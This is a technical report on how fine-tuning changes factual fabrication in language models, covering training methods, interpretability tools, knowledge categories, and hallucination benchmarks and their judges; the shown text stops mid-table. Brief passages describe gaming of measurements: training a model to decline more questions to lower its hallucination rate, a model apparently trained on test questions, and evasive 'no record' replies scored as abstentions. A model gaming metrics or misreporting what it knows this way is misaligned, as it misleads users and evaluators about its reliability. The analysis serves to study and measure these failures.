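# Effects of Fine-Tuning on Factual Fabrication in Language Models

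## What fine-tuning can change in a language model

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. It can answer questions on almost any subject, but some of its answers are false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Most papers call this kind of error "hallucination". A plainer name is "fabrication", meaning a false statement of fact that a model presents as true.

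After a model's first round of training, developers usually train it further on a smaller set of examples or rewards before releasing it. This fine-tuning can make fabrication more or less common, depending partly on the training method and partly on what the training changes in the model.

### The stages of training

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across a huge body of text. Most of a model's facts come from this stage, since a model can't reliably complete "The capital of France is" without some trace of the answer in its weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the initial pretraining run for their larger model, which has 32 billion weights, covered 5.5 trillion tokens. Together with two shorter runs on more specialized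 text, it took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, while all the fine-tuning that followed took about nine days. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that fine-tuning accounted for only about 5% of the computing behind the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, but reports a steep rise since then.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of prediction on a small, selected set of prompts with ready-made answers. In the notation of Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize

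$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the given answer, $D$ the set of such pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over that set, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the answer. The formula rewards the model only for imitating the given answers, regardless of whether it could state the facts in them before fine-tuning.

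Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. People can choose the preferred answers, but developers often use other models to supply them. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the Olmo 3 data include 125,000 pairs in which a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights wrote the preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. The larger model's answer may be more accurate, longer, or more polite, and the model being trained can learn any of these differences because nothing in the pair identifies which one matters.

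Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself. A scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and training raises the probability of answers that score well, usually with a penalty for diverging far from the starting model. The rule may be a second model that predicts human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it is often a program that checks the result, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. How the rule scores "I don't know" matters a great deal, and Kalai and colleagues argue that common grading schemes favor guessing.

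Developers can carry out any of these methods by adjusting every weight, or they can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which is far cheaper. A model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices beside it, in the form that *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) gives:

$$W = W_0 + \gamma BA.$$

If $W_0$ is an $m \times n$ matrix, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$, where the rank $r$ is a small number such as 16. The factor $\gamma$ scales the change. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a total of 37.7 million trained numbers for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

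LoRA saves resources but can perform worse than full fine-tuning, depending on the task. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews comparisons of the two methods, including one on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. In that comparison, LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning both in instruction training and in continued pretraining on new text. Rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction training. This fits the idea that learning to follow instructions takes a smaller change to the weights than absorbing new material does. But LoRA's thin matrices can store facts too, so a developer who uses it may still teach the model new ones.

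### Facts, use and wording

To see how these methods might change a single answer, suppose that an obscure nineteenth-century bridge engineer named Edmund Harle died in Whitby. Someone asks a pretrained model which town he died in, and it answers "York".

Fine-tuning could change this answer by changing the facts stored in the weights. Perhaps the pretraining text never mentioned Harle's death, and the model answered "York" because it was a likely town for an English engineer of the period. If a developer adds the sentence "Edmund Harle died in Whitby" to the training examples and repeats it often enough, the model gains that fact and answers "Whitby". Fine-tuning could also make the model lose a fact, if training on the lives of other engineers disrupted a link between Harle and Whitby that pretraining had built.

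A model may already store a fact that it fails to give when asked directly. Suppose its pretraining text included a county history that mentions a man named Harle. The model correctly completes "Harle spent his last years in the port of" with "Whitby", but when asked where Harle spent his last years, it answers "York". The developer then fine-tunes the model on questions about other people, using only details it could already state. Afterwards, the model answers the direct question about Harle with "Whitby" too. No training example mentioned him, so fine-tuning changed how the model uses a fact it had already stored.

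Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses stored concepts. Suppose the weights contain no information about Harle's death, but the model has an internal signal that differs between familiar and unfamiliar names. Fine-tuning might give this signal more influence over the output, so that the model replies that it does not know. Such a reply, or a refusal to answer, is called an abstention.

Finally, the tuned model might reply, "Edmund Harle, the celebrated bridge engineer, died in York." Only the wording has changed, and the answer is still false. In a real example with a true answer, Lambert gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B and to Tülu 3 405B, which was fine-tuned from it. Both models correctly named George W. Bush, but the pretrained model then ran on into loosely related web text, while Tülu 3 gave the name and the dates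 of his presidency in two sentences and stopped.

In practice, one round of fine-tuning can change the facts a model stores, how it uses them and how it words its answers, since all three depend on the same weights. To separate stored facts from their use, researchers test the model before fine-tuning. They ask each question many times with varied prompts, and count a fact as known if the model can state it and unknown if it never does. The test is useful but tends to undercount stored facts, because a fact may be in the weights even if none of the prompts elicits it.

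Researchers disagree about how much ordinary fine-tuning changes beyond wording. Lambert discusses the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly selects a format. He thinks this understates the effect of fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a model's scores on a range of reasoning tests. In his view, fine-tuning draws out abilities already latent in the pretrained model, though he expects this to hold mainly for light fine-tuning and less for the enormous reinforcement learning runs at leading laboratories. Light fine-tuning is the relevant case for factual questions, and his view makes it at least plausible that it could make a model answer more accurately without teaching it anything new.

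### Activations, features and how to read them

A model's answers do not always show whether fine-tuning changed the facts it stores or how the model uses them. Researchers therefore also look at activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text. Unlike weights, activations change from one text to the next.

At each token the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles on the workings of these models, describes how each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, write the step as

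$$b^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(\text{LayerNorm}(h^{\ell-1})), \qquad h^{\ell} = b^{\ell} + \text{MLP}(\text{LayerNorm}(b^{\ell})).$$

The vector $h^{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering block $\ell$ of the model, $b^{\ell}$ is the stream halfway through the block, and $h^{\ell}$ is the stream leaving it. LayerNorm rescales the numbers. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at one token. Because every block adds to the stream, later blocks can still use what earlier ones added.

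Single numbers in a model are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neuron that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction that spreads over many numbers and overlaps with other directions. A direction that corresponds to a concept is called a feature.

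A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that tries to recover these directions. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers, typically the residual stream after some block, and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a long list of $m$. Shu and colleagues describe an encoder and a decoder, which in column-vector notation are

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

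The vector $f$ has $m$ entries, and its entry $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ in this activation. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $d$ columns, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of $m$ constants. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The vector $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns, and column $k$, written $v_k$, is the direction of feature $k$. The last symbol, $b_{\text{dec}}$, is a list of $d$ constants. Training the SAE means minimizing

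$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1,$$

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, the second is the sum of the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to interpret but loses more of the original activation.

*Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses SAEs with about 32,000 features for GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 numbers. The features come without labels, so researchers name each one by looking at the texts that activate it most, or by changing it and observing the effect (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026). Both methods involve judgment, and a neat label may fit only some of the texts that activate the feature.

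Still, features give "use" a more precise meaning. Suppose a model processes the question about Harle before and after fine-tuning, and the same directions $v_k$ describe its activations both times, but the strengths $f_k$ differ. This is reweighting, a change in when and how strongly existing features are active, with no new features or facts. Whether real fine-tuning works this way is an empirical question, and there is some evidence that it reuses existing features.

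Steering tests whether a feature affects the answer, which a difference in strengths does not prove. It adds the feature's direction to the activations or subtracts it, without changing the weights. Dimakopoulos and colleagues add the vector $c\,a\,s\,v_k$ to the residual stream, where $c$ is 1 or −1, $a$ is a chosen strength and $s$ is the average length of activation vectors at that layer. The announcement of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public collection of interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models, gives an example. By default the model replied that it had no feelings or personal preferences, but with a set of "pirate" features switched on, it said it was fond of plundering treasure.

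A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether a claim is true, without changing the model's output. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built one from simple statements that place a city in a country. They took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements as a direction of truth, then classified new statements by where their activations fell along it. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it when answering, so Du and colleagues also used the direction for steering.

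### What counts as a fabrication

Papers on hallucination differ in what they count. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), uses the word for content that is false, contradicts itself, or has no reliable basis. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists "factual fabrication" as one subtype of factual error, a narrower sense than the one used in this report. Because of such differences, two studies of the same models can report different rates.

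The broadest usable definition of fabrication is any false claim. Dimakopoulos and colleagues come close to this definition by counting every answer that doesn't match the reference answer. This is reasonable in their experiments because the questions call for short factual answers and the models were not trained to abstain. But if a model often said "I don't know", the same method would count honest replies as fabrications.

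*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination more narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. If the model says Harle died in York, but it could not have given the correct answer, Whitby, before fine-tuning, its claim is false but does not count as a hallucination. This definition isolates the damage that fine-tuning does. It also gives the pretrained model a hallucination rate of zero, so it can show harm or the prevention of harm, but not an improvement over the pretrained model.

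Some researchers also count a claim as a hallucination if it contradicts a document in the prompt. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a prompt stating that Google was founded in 2001 and a model that answers 1998. The answer is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text. "Fabrication", as used here, excludes such errors, which are failures to follow a source rather than to recall a fact.

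*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines "hallucination" differently, as output that conflicts with the prompt or with the model's training data. An outdated answer that agrees with the training data is then a factual error but not a hallucination. The distinction is sound in principle, because a model can avoid inventing answers by abstaining, but abstaining cannot update its knowledge. It is hard to apply when developers keep their training data private, and *HalluLens* itself builds test questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models trained on it. It is easier to check whether an answer is true, at least for dates and places. This report therefore counts a false answer about Harle as a fabrication whatever the training data contained, and a separate test is needed to establish whether the model could have given the right answer.

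Experiments can test whether a model fabricates less after fine-tuning that teaches it no new facts and changes only when and how strongly it relies on the concepts it already has.

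## How fabrication is measured

To measure how fine-tuning affects fabrication, researchers have to find out which facts the model could state before fine-tuning, then compare how often it makes false claims before and after. The result depends heavily on the choice of denominator and on the judge that decides whether a claim is true.

### Sorting facts by what a model knows

Most experiments on this subject use closed-book question answering, in which a model answers factual questions from its own weights, without documents or search. A common source is EntityQuestions, a set of short-answer questions based on facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. A fact linking Paris to France, for example, becomes "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman,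 Yona and colleagues (2024) used 12 relations for training and testing, and held back seven others to see whether an effect spread to different kinds of question.

The same paper introduced SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which sorts facts by how reliably a pretrained model states them. The researchers build 10 prompts for each question. Each prompt puts four randomly chosen questions and answers about the same relation before the question, because a pretrained model hasn't learned to follow instructions and needs examples of the answer format. For each prompt, they collect one greedy answer (temperature 0), in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers (temperature 0.5), which involve some randomness. That makes 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question.

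The quantity $P_{\text{Correct}}(q, a; M, T)$ is the fraction of these answers to question $q$ that match the reference answer $a$, for model $M$ at temperature $T$. In the table below, $P_0$ is this fraction for the greedy answers and $P_{+}$ is the fraction for the sampled ones. The shares show how the questions in EntityQuestions were sorted for PaLM 2-S, the Google model in the study.

| Category | Condition | Example | Share |
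|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | $P_0 = 1$ | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | $0 < P_0 < 1$ | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | $P_0 = 0$ and $P_{+} > 0$ | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | $P_0 = 0$ and $P_{+} = 0$ | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

A later check supported the Unknown category. After fine-tuning on other questions, no version of the model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. When Gekhman and colleagues repeated the sorting with fewer than 10 prompts, accuracy on the "Unknown" questions rose, presumably because the category now included some facts that the model could state. The full sorting requires 170 answers per question, or more than 15 million for the whole dataset, and has to be repeated for each new model.

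The boundary between WeaklyKnown and Unknown is less convincing. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model that sometimes answers correctly must have some association with the fact. But for McGrew's occupation, the sampled answers included both "musician" and "journalist", and a model that knew nothing about him could guess a common occupation at least once in 160 attempts. WeaklyKnown probably mixes faint knowledge with lucky guesses, with a larger share of guesses when the answer is easier to guess.

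Kaplan and colleagues reuse SliCK to separate three effects of fine-tuning. Accuracy on known facts in the training data shows whether the model has learned the task format, and accuracy on unknown facts in that data shows whether it has learned new facts. Accuracy on a separate set of HighlyKnown facts, kept out of training, shows what it has lost. This last set can reveal only damage, so improvement has to be measured on MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts. On those, fine-tuning could produce a recall gain, meaning that the model answers more of the same questions correctly without having been taught new facts.

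### Scoring short answers

Public benchmarks put the same questions to every model, regardless of what each model knows, and report one or two summary scores. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that were hard for the leading models of the time. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong reference answers and a lot of repetition in the original, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and corrected the answers where they could.

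In SimpleQA Verified, a second language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Let $c$, $i$ and $a$ be the number of answers with each grade, and $N = c + i + a$ the number of questions. The score is the harmonic mean, or F1, of the share of all questions that the model got right, $c/N$, and the share of attempted questions that it got right, $c/(c+i)$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{c}{N} \cdot \frac{c}{c+i}}{\frac{c}{N} + \frac{c}{c+i}} = \frac{2c}{N + c + i}.$$

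A wrong answer adds one more to the score's denominator than an abstention does, so abstaining scores only slightly better than answering wrongly. Two models that behave very differently can therefore get the same score. In results that Haas and colleagues published in September 2025, Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2, although Claude attempted 35.5% of the questions and Gemini attempted 96.9%. Subtracting the correct answers from the attempts shows that Claude gave false answers to about 16% of all questions and Gemini to about 69%.

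AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, treats errors more severely. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, add a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail. With $p$ as the number of such answers, they define

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{c + p + i + a},$$

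$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}.$$

The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels a right one, and an abstention counts as zero. The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are false.

These measures can diverge widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions before fine-tuning and gets 40 right and 60 wrong, with no abstentions. It is then fine-tuned in two different ways, producing Model A and Model B. On the same questions, Model A gets 40 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 40, while Model B gets 55 right and 45 wrong. No answer is partially correct.

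| | Before | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 40 | 55 |
| Wrong | 60 | 20 | 45 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong / all | 60% | 20% | 45% |
| Wrong / attempted | 60% | 33% | 45% |
| Wrong / (wrong + abstained) | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| SimpleQA Verified F1 | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| AA-Omniscience net score | −20 | 20 | 10 |

Model B gives 15 fewer false answers and 15 more correct ones than the original model, yet its hallucination rate stays at 100%. This rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it, here equals wrong / (wrong + abstained), so a model that never abstains scores 100% unless it answers every question correctly. Model A gives no more correct answers than the original, but its rate drops to 33% because it now declines many questions. F1 ranks B above A, while the net score ranks A above B. Both rankings are reasonable, since some users would prefer the 15 more correct answers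 B gives than A, and others the 25 fewer false answers A gives than B.

Model A is also an ideal case, because it declined only questions that it would have got wrong. Suppose instead that the original model declined 40 questions at random. It would get about 24 right and 36 wrong. Its hallucination rate would fall from 100% to 47%, and its net score would rise from −20 to −12, although it would be no better at telling what it knows. Wrong / attempted would stay at 60%, which makes it the better check on whether a model declines the right questions. A model that declined everything would have a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested, though none of those models came close to doing so.

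Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, then repeated the training with "I don't know" as the answer to each unknown one. At the best stopping point, the first model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The second answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, or 36.3% of all questions. False answers fell from 57.0% to about 22.4% of all questions, but correct answers also fell by nearly seven percentage points. Making fewer false claims by answering less often or in less detail might be called selective answering. To distinguish it from better recall, researchers can compare models at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered.

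Coverage in turn depends on the prompt. AA-Omniscience tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The research organization Epoch AI first ran SimpleQA Verified with no added instruction. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding an instruction that calls the test "a guessing game" with no penalty for errors. The average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI now reports plain accuracy. A comparison before and after fine-tuning therefore needs identical prompts, preferably including one that invites abstention and one that discourages it. Accuracy under forced guessing measures recall more cleanly, although it also credits lucky guesses.

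The choice of questions also affects what a test can measure. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, in which Wikipedia must support every answer, so models have probably seen the facts in pretraining. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues instead drew expert-level questions from sources such as technical documentation and legislation, and favored recent material. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to mean that the model never learned the fact. Wikipedia-based questions seem better suited to detecting improvements in recall, and AA-Omniscience to testing whether a model can recognize gaps in its knowledge.

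### Current scores on AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models in the first AA-Omniscience results scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. Models have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, which covers a version launched in October 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing the two versions' scores directly, because the new one has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and leaves out those that most models could answer. But that change lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the rise.

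The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 imply that it answered about 12% of the questions falsely, the difference between 79 and 67. Dividing that by the 21% of questions it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. The lowest rates on the page belong to two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, both at 4%, and to LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion weights, at 8%. Whatever its accuracy, LFM3-1.7B can't have answered more than 8% of the questions falsely, which is fewer than the overall leader did. A very small model can achieve a low rate by declining most questions. The most accurate model is thus not the one that fabricates least, and a developer who reported only the hallucination rate could make a model look better by training it to decline more questions.

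High scores can also come from training on the test questions. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct had seen the SimpleQA Verified questions. This would be a serious flaw in fine-tuning research, because newly learned facts would look like better recall. AA-Omniscience keeps most of its questions private. Across 86 models, scores on its public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign overall that models trained on the public ones.

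### Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single grade for the whole text would not be very informative. In 2023, FActScore popularized splitting the text into atomic claims, each stating one fact, and checking them one at a time. For example, the sentence "Edmund Harle, the celebrated bridge engineer, died in York" claims that Harle was a bridge engineer, which is true, and that he died in York, which is false. "Celebrated" is hard to check, so a sensible procedure leaves it out. The judge also has to make each claim self-contained, since "he died there" cannot be checked without the sentence before it.

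SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), released in 2024 with a question set called LongFact, automated the checking with web searches. One model extracts the claims. For each claim, a model writes a search query, reads the short snippets that Google returns, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that the snippets may miss evidence in a table or deep in a document, so SAFE can reject a true claim. An ambiguous snippet can also lead it to accept a false one. LongFact has also become too easy for strong models. Only about 1% of the GPT-5 family's claims on it are false, even without web access.

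Fine-tuning can reduce the number of false claims in an answer without reducing the rate. Suppose it cuts a model's answer from 20 claims, 8 of them false, to 10 claims, 4 of them false. The number of false claims halves, but the rate stays at 40%, and the number of true claims also halves, from 12 to 6. Researchers therefore often report both precision, the share of the model's claims that are true, and recall, the share of the true claims in a complete answer that the model includes. If a complete answer would contain 20 true claims, recall falls from 60% to 30% while precision stays at 60%.

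HalluHard is a newer and harder test of this kind. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Fan and colleagues took most of the legal questions from an existing set and had a language model generate the research questions from paper abstracts and the medical ones from published guidelines. Each conversation has three turns. The tested model answers the opening question and then two natural follow-ups written by a second model. Both models see the whole conversation so far. Except in programming, the prompt always asks for citations in the text.

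To judge an answer, the system extracts claims that come with a citation and searches for evidence, stopping when a model decides that it has enough or after five rounds. Unlike SAFE, it opens the cited web pages and PDF files, then selects the most relevant passages. It gives one verdict on whether the cited work exists as described and another on whether the work supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the rate is

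$$H = \frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{extracted and verifiable claims}}.$$

To keep costs down, the researchers used 100 opening questions from each of the three cited domains and drew five claims at random from each answer, for at most 1,500 claims per domain. The fixed number keeps long answers from counting more than short ones. A model can still lower its fabrication rate by leaving out risky details, such as exact dates and figures, so a fair comparison also needs answers that are equally detailed.

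In the published results, from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average rate, 30.2%. Without search, its rate was 60.0%, and the lowest was 53.8%, for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. These are not rates of fabrication in the sense used here, because many of the failures come from checking whether the cited source supports the claim. A true claim can fail that check, although a false statement about what a source contains is arguably also a fabrication. On research questions without search, 38.6% of Claude's claims failed the check on the reference and 83.9% failed the check on the content. The averages also combine rates per claim with rates per answer, because programming answers rarely have citations and the judge marks a whole programming answer as hallucinated if it contains a single invented package or function.

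The reasoning results show why it helps to report the number of claims. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 without reasoning made 1,267 checkable claims, and 46.4% of them were hallucinated. At its highest reasoning setting, it made 1,477 checkable claims, and 25.7% were hallucinated. The rate fell even though the model made more claims, so shorter answers can't explain the improvement.

The conversational design measures fabrication in later turns, which single questions cannot. In the cited domains, rates tended to rise in those turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later, apparently because the model built on its own mistakes. The drawback for a study of fine-tuning is that the follow-up questions depend on earlier answers, so a model would face different second and third questions before and after training. Researchers could script the conversation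 in advance, but it would be less realistic.

Fan and colleagues also asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models fabricated more about the obscure items and declined to answer more often about the invented ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items appear in the training data just enough to encourage a guess. If so, a benchmark made only of invented names would underestimate how often a model makes up facts about an obscure person like Harle.

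### How reliable the judges are

Nearly all of these scores come from language models grading other language models, and the graders make mistakes. Grading is easiest when there is a short reference answer, but even then some answers are hard to grade. To find them, Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark the same answers 10 times with high randomness, then read the ones on which its grades disagreed most. One problem was approximate numbers. For example, the grader had rejected 8,333 as the number of UN volunteers in certain missions because the reference answer was 8,282. The revised benchmark accepts a range of answers to each such question, in this case about 1% either way.

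Evasive answers are harder to grade. When asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model replied that the show never gives the number, but the reference answer is seven. Haas and colleagues revised the grading prompt so that such replies count as not attempted. That makes the grades more consistent, but if the show does give the number, the reply is a false statement. A model that learned to say "there is no record of this" instead of "I don't know" would fabricate more than its score showed.

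Grading instructions can be inconsistent too. In the prompt that Jackson and colleagues published, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28. Such cases could matter for the gains of a few points that fine-tuning studies often report, though they hardly matter for a gap of 20 points between two models.

For long answers, the best direct evidence comes from Fan and colleagues. Two postgraduate students spent about 10 hours checking just over 120 claims from 10 answers to research questions. They agreed on 93.5% of the verdicts about references and 92.5% of those about content. The HalluHard judge matched their agreed verdicts 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% on content, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. The lead over SAFE on content is about seven claims in a single domain, so it is at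 most weak evidence that the HalluHard judge is better. It is more believable that both judges do worse on content than on references, since reading a technical paper correctly is harder than confirming that it exists.

Judges do much worse when they have to rely on their own knowledge to spot errors. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted false details in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions, then asked 14 models whether each text contained a hallucination. "Uncertain" earned half a point, so always giving that answer would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 84%, but most of the others scored between 50% and 70%, and they were even worse at finding and correcting the false detail. Web search helped only partly. Today's leading models are newer and may do better, but the result is still a good reason to distrust any fabrication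 rate that relies on a judge's own knowledge, without a reference answer or retrieved sources.

A rough calculation shows what judge error does to a comparison. Let $r$ be the true share of false claims, $\alpha$ the chance that the judge rejects a true claim, and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a false one. The measured rate is

$$\hat{r} = (1 - \beta)\,r + \alpha\,(1 - r).$$

If the judge accepts 10% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones, a real drop in the fabrication rate from 40% to 30% is measured as a drop from 42% to 34%. As long as these error rates are the same before and after fine-tuning, they make a real improvement look smaller but don't create a false one. However, fine-tuning may change the model's wording in a way that affects the judge. If plainer sentences halve the chance that the judge rejects a true claim, from 10% to 5%, the measured rate falls from 42% to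 39% even though the true rate is still 40%. A study that reports an improvement of that size needs people to check a sample of claims from both versions of the model, without knowing which version wrote them.

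## What happens when fine-tuning adds new facts

Fine-tuning data often contains facts that a model did not learn in pretraining, because people or other models wrote the answers. By 2023, John Schulman and several others had suggested that training on such data encourages fabrication, since it rewards the model for stating things it has no basis for. Gekhman and colleagues tested this idea in a controlled experiment. Their results, and later experiments that separate learning a task from learning facts, can be compared with the effects of fine-tuning that teaches no new facts.

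### A controlled test

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 question-answer pairs. The sets had the same mix of relations but differed in the share of facts that SliCK had classed as Unknown. Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which time the model could reproduce every training answer. No subject or answer from the test set appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to rely on what it had learned before fine-tuning. The researchers avoided invented facts because a false birthplace for Barack Obama, for example, would contradict a fact the model had already learned instead of adding a new one.

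The model learned to give the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. It usually performed best after 5 to 10 epochs, when it could reproduce most of the known training answers but few of the unknown ones. When half the training facts were unknown, test accuracy then fell from 43.0% to 38.8% as the model learned the remaining answers.

To test whether unknown examples were harmful or merely took the place of useful known ones, the researchers removed them and trained on the rest. At the best stopping point, removing them made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, however, models that had learned the unknown facts did worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. Long training on known facts alone did little damage.

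A linear regression summarizes the pattern. If $A$ is test accuracy in percent, $|D|$ the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer, then

$$A = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but it is only approximate. When all the facts in the fine-tuning set were unknown and the model learned all of them, the equation gives an accuracy of 28.6%, while the measured accuracy was 25.8%. In that case, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training, so the model was losing facts that it had stated reliably.

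The harm also extended to the seven relations that the researchers had kept out of training, where it was at most 6 points, compared with 14 for the relations in training. Learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers without support from its own knowledge. In their "I don't know" experiment, accuracy on attempted questions did not fall with longer training, so the harm came from learning to answer unfamiliar questions rather than from the questions themselves.

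### Separating the task from the facts

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. These facts covered which country a place is in, capitals, the language of a written work, and the country a work came from. In the first one or two epochs, the model learned to answer in the required format, and its accuracy on held-out known facts reached about 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once the model had learned nearly all of them.

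The researchers next trained only some of the weights. The table gives the share of correct answers at the end of training.

| Weights trained | Facts in training | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
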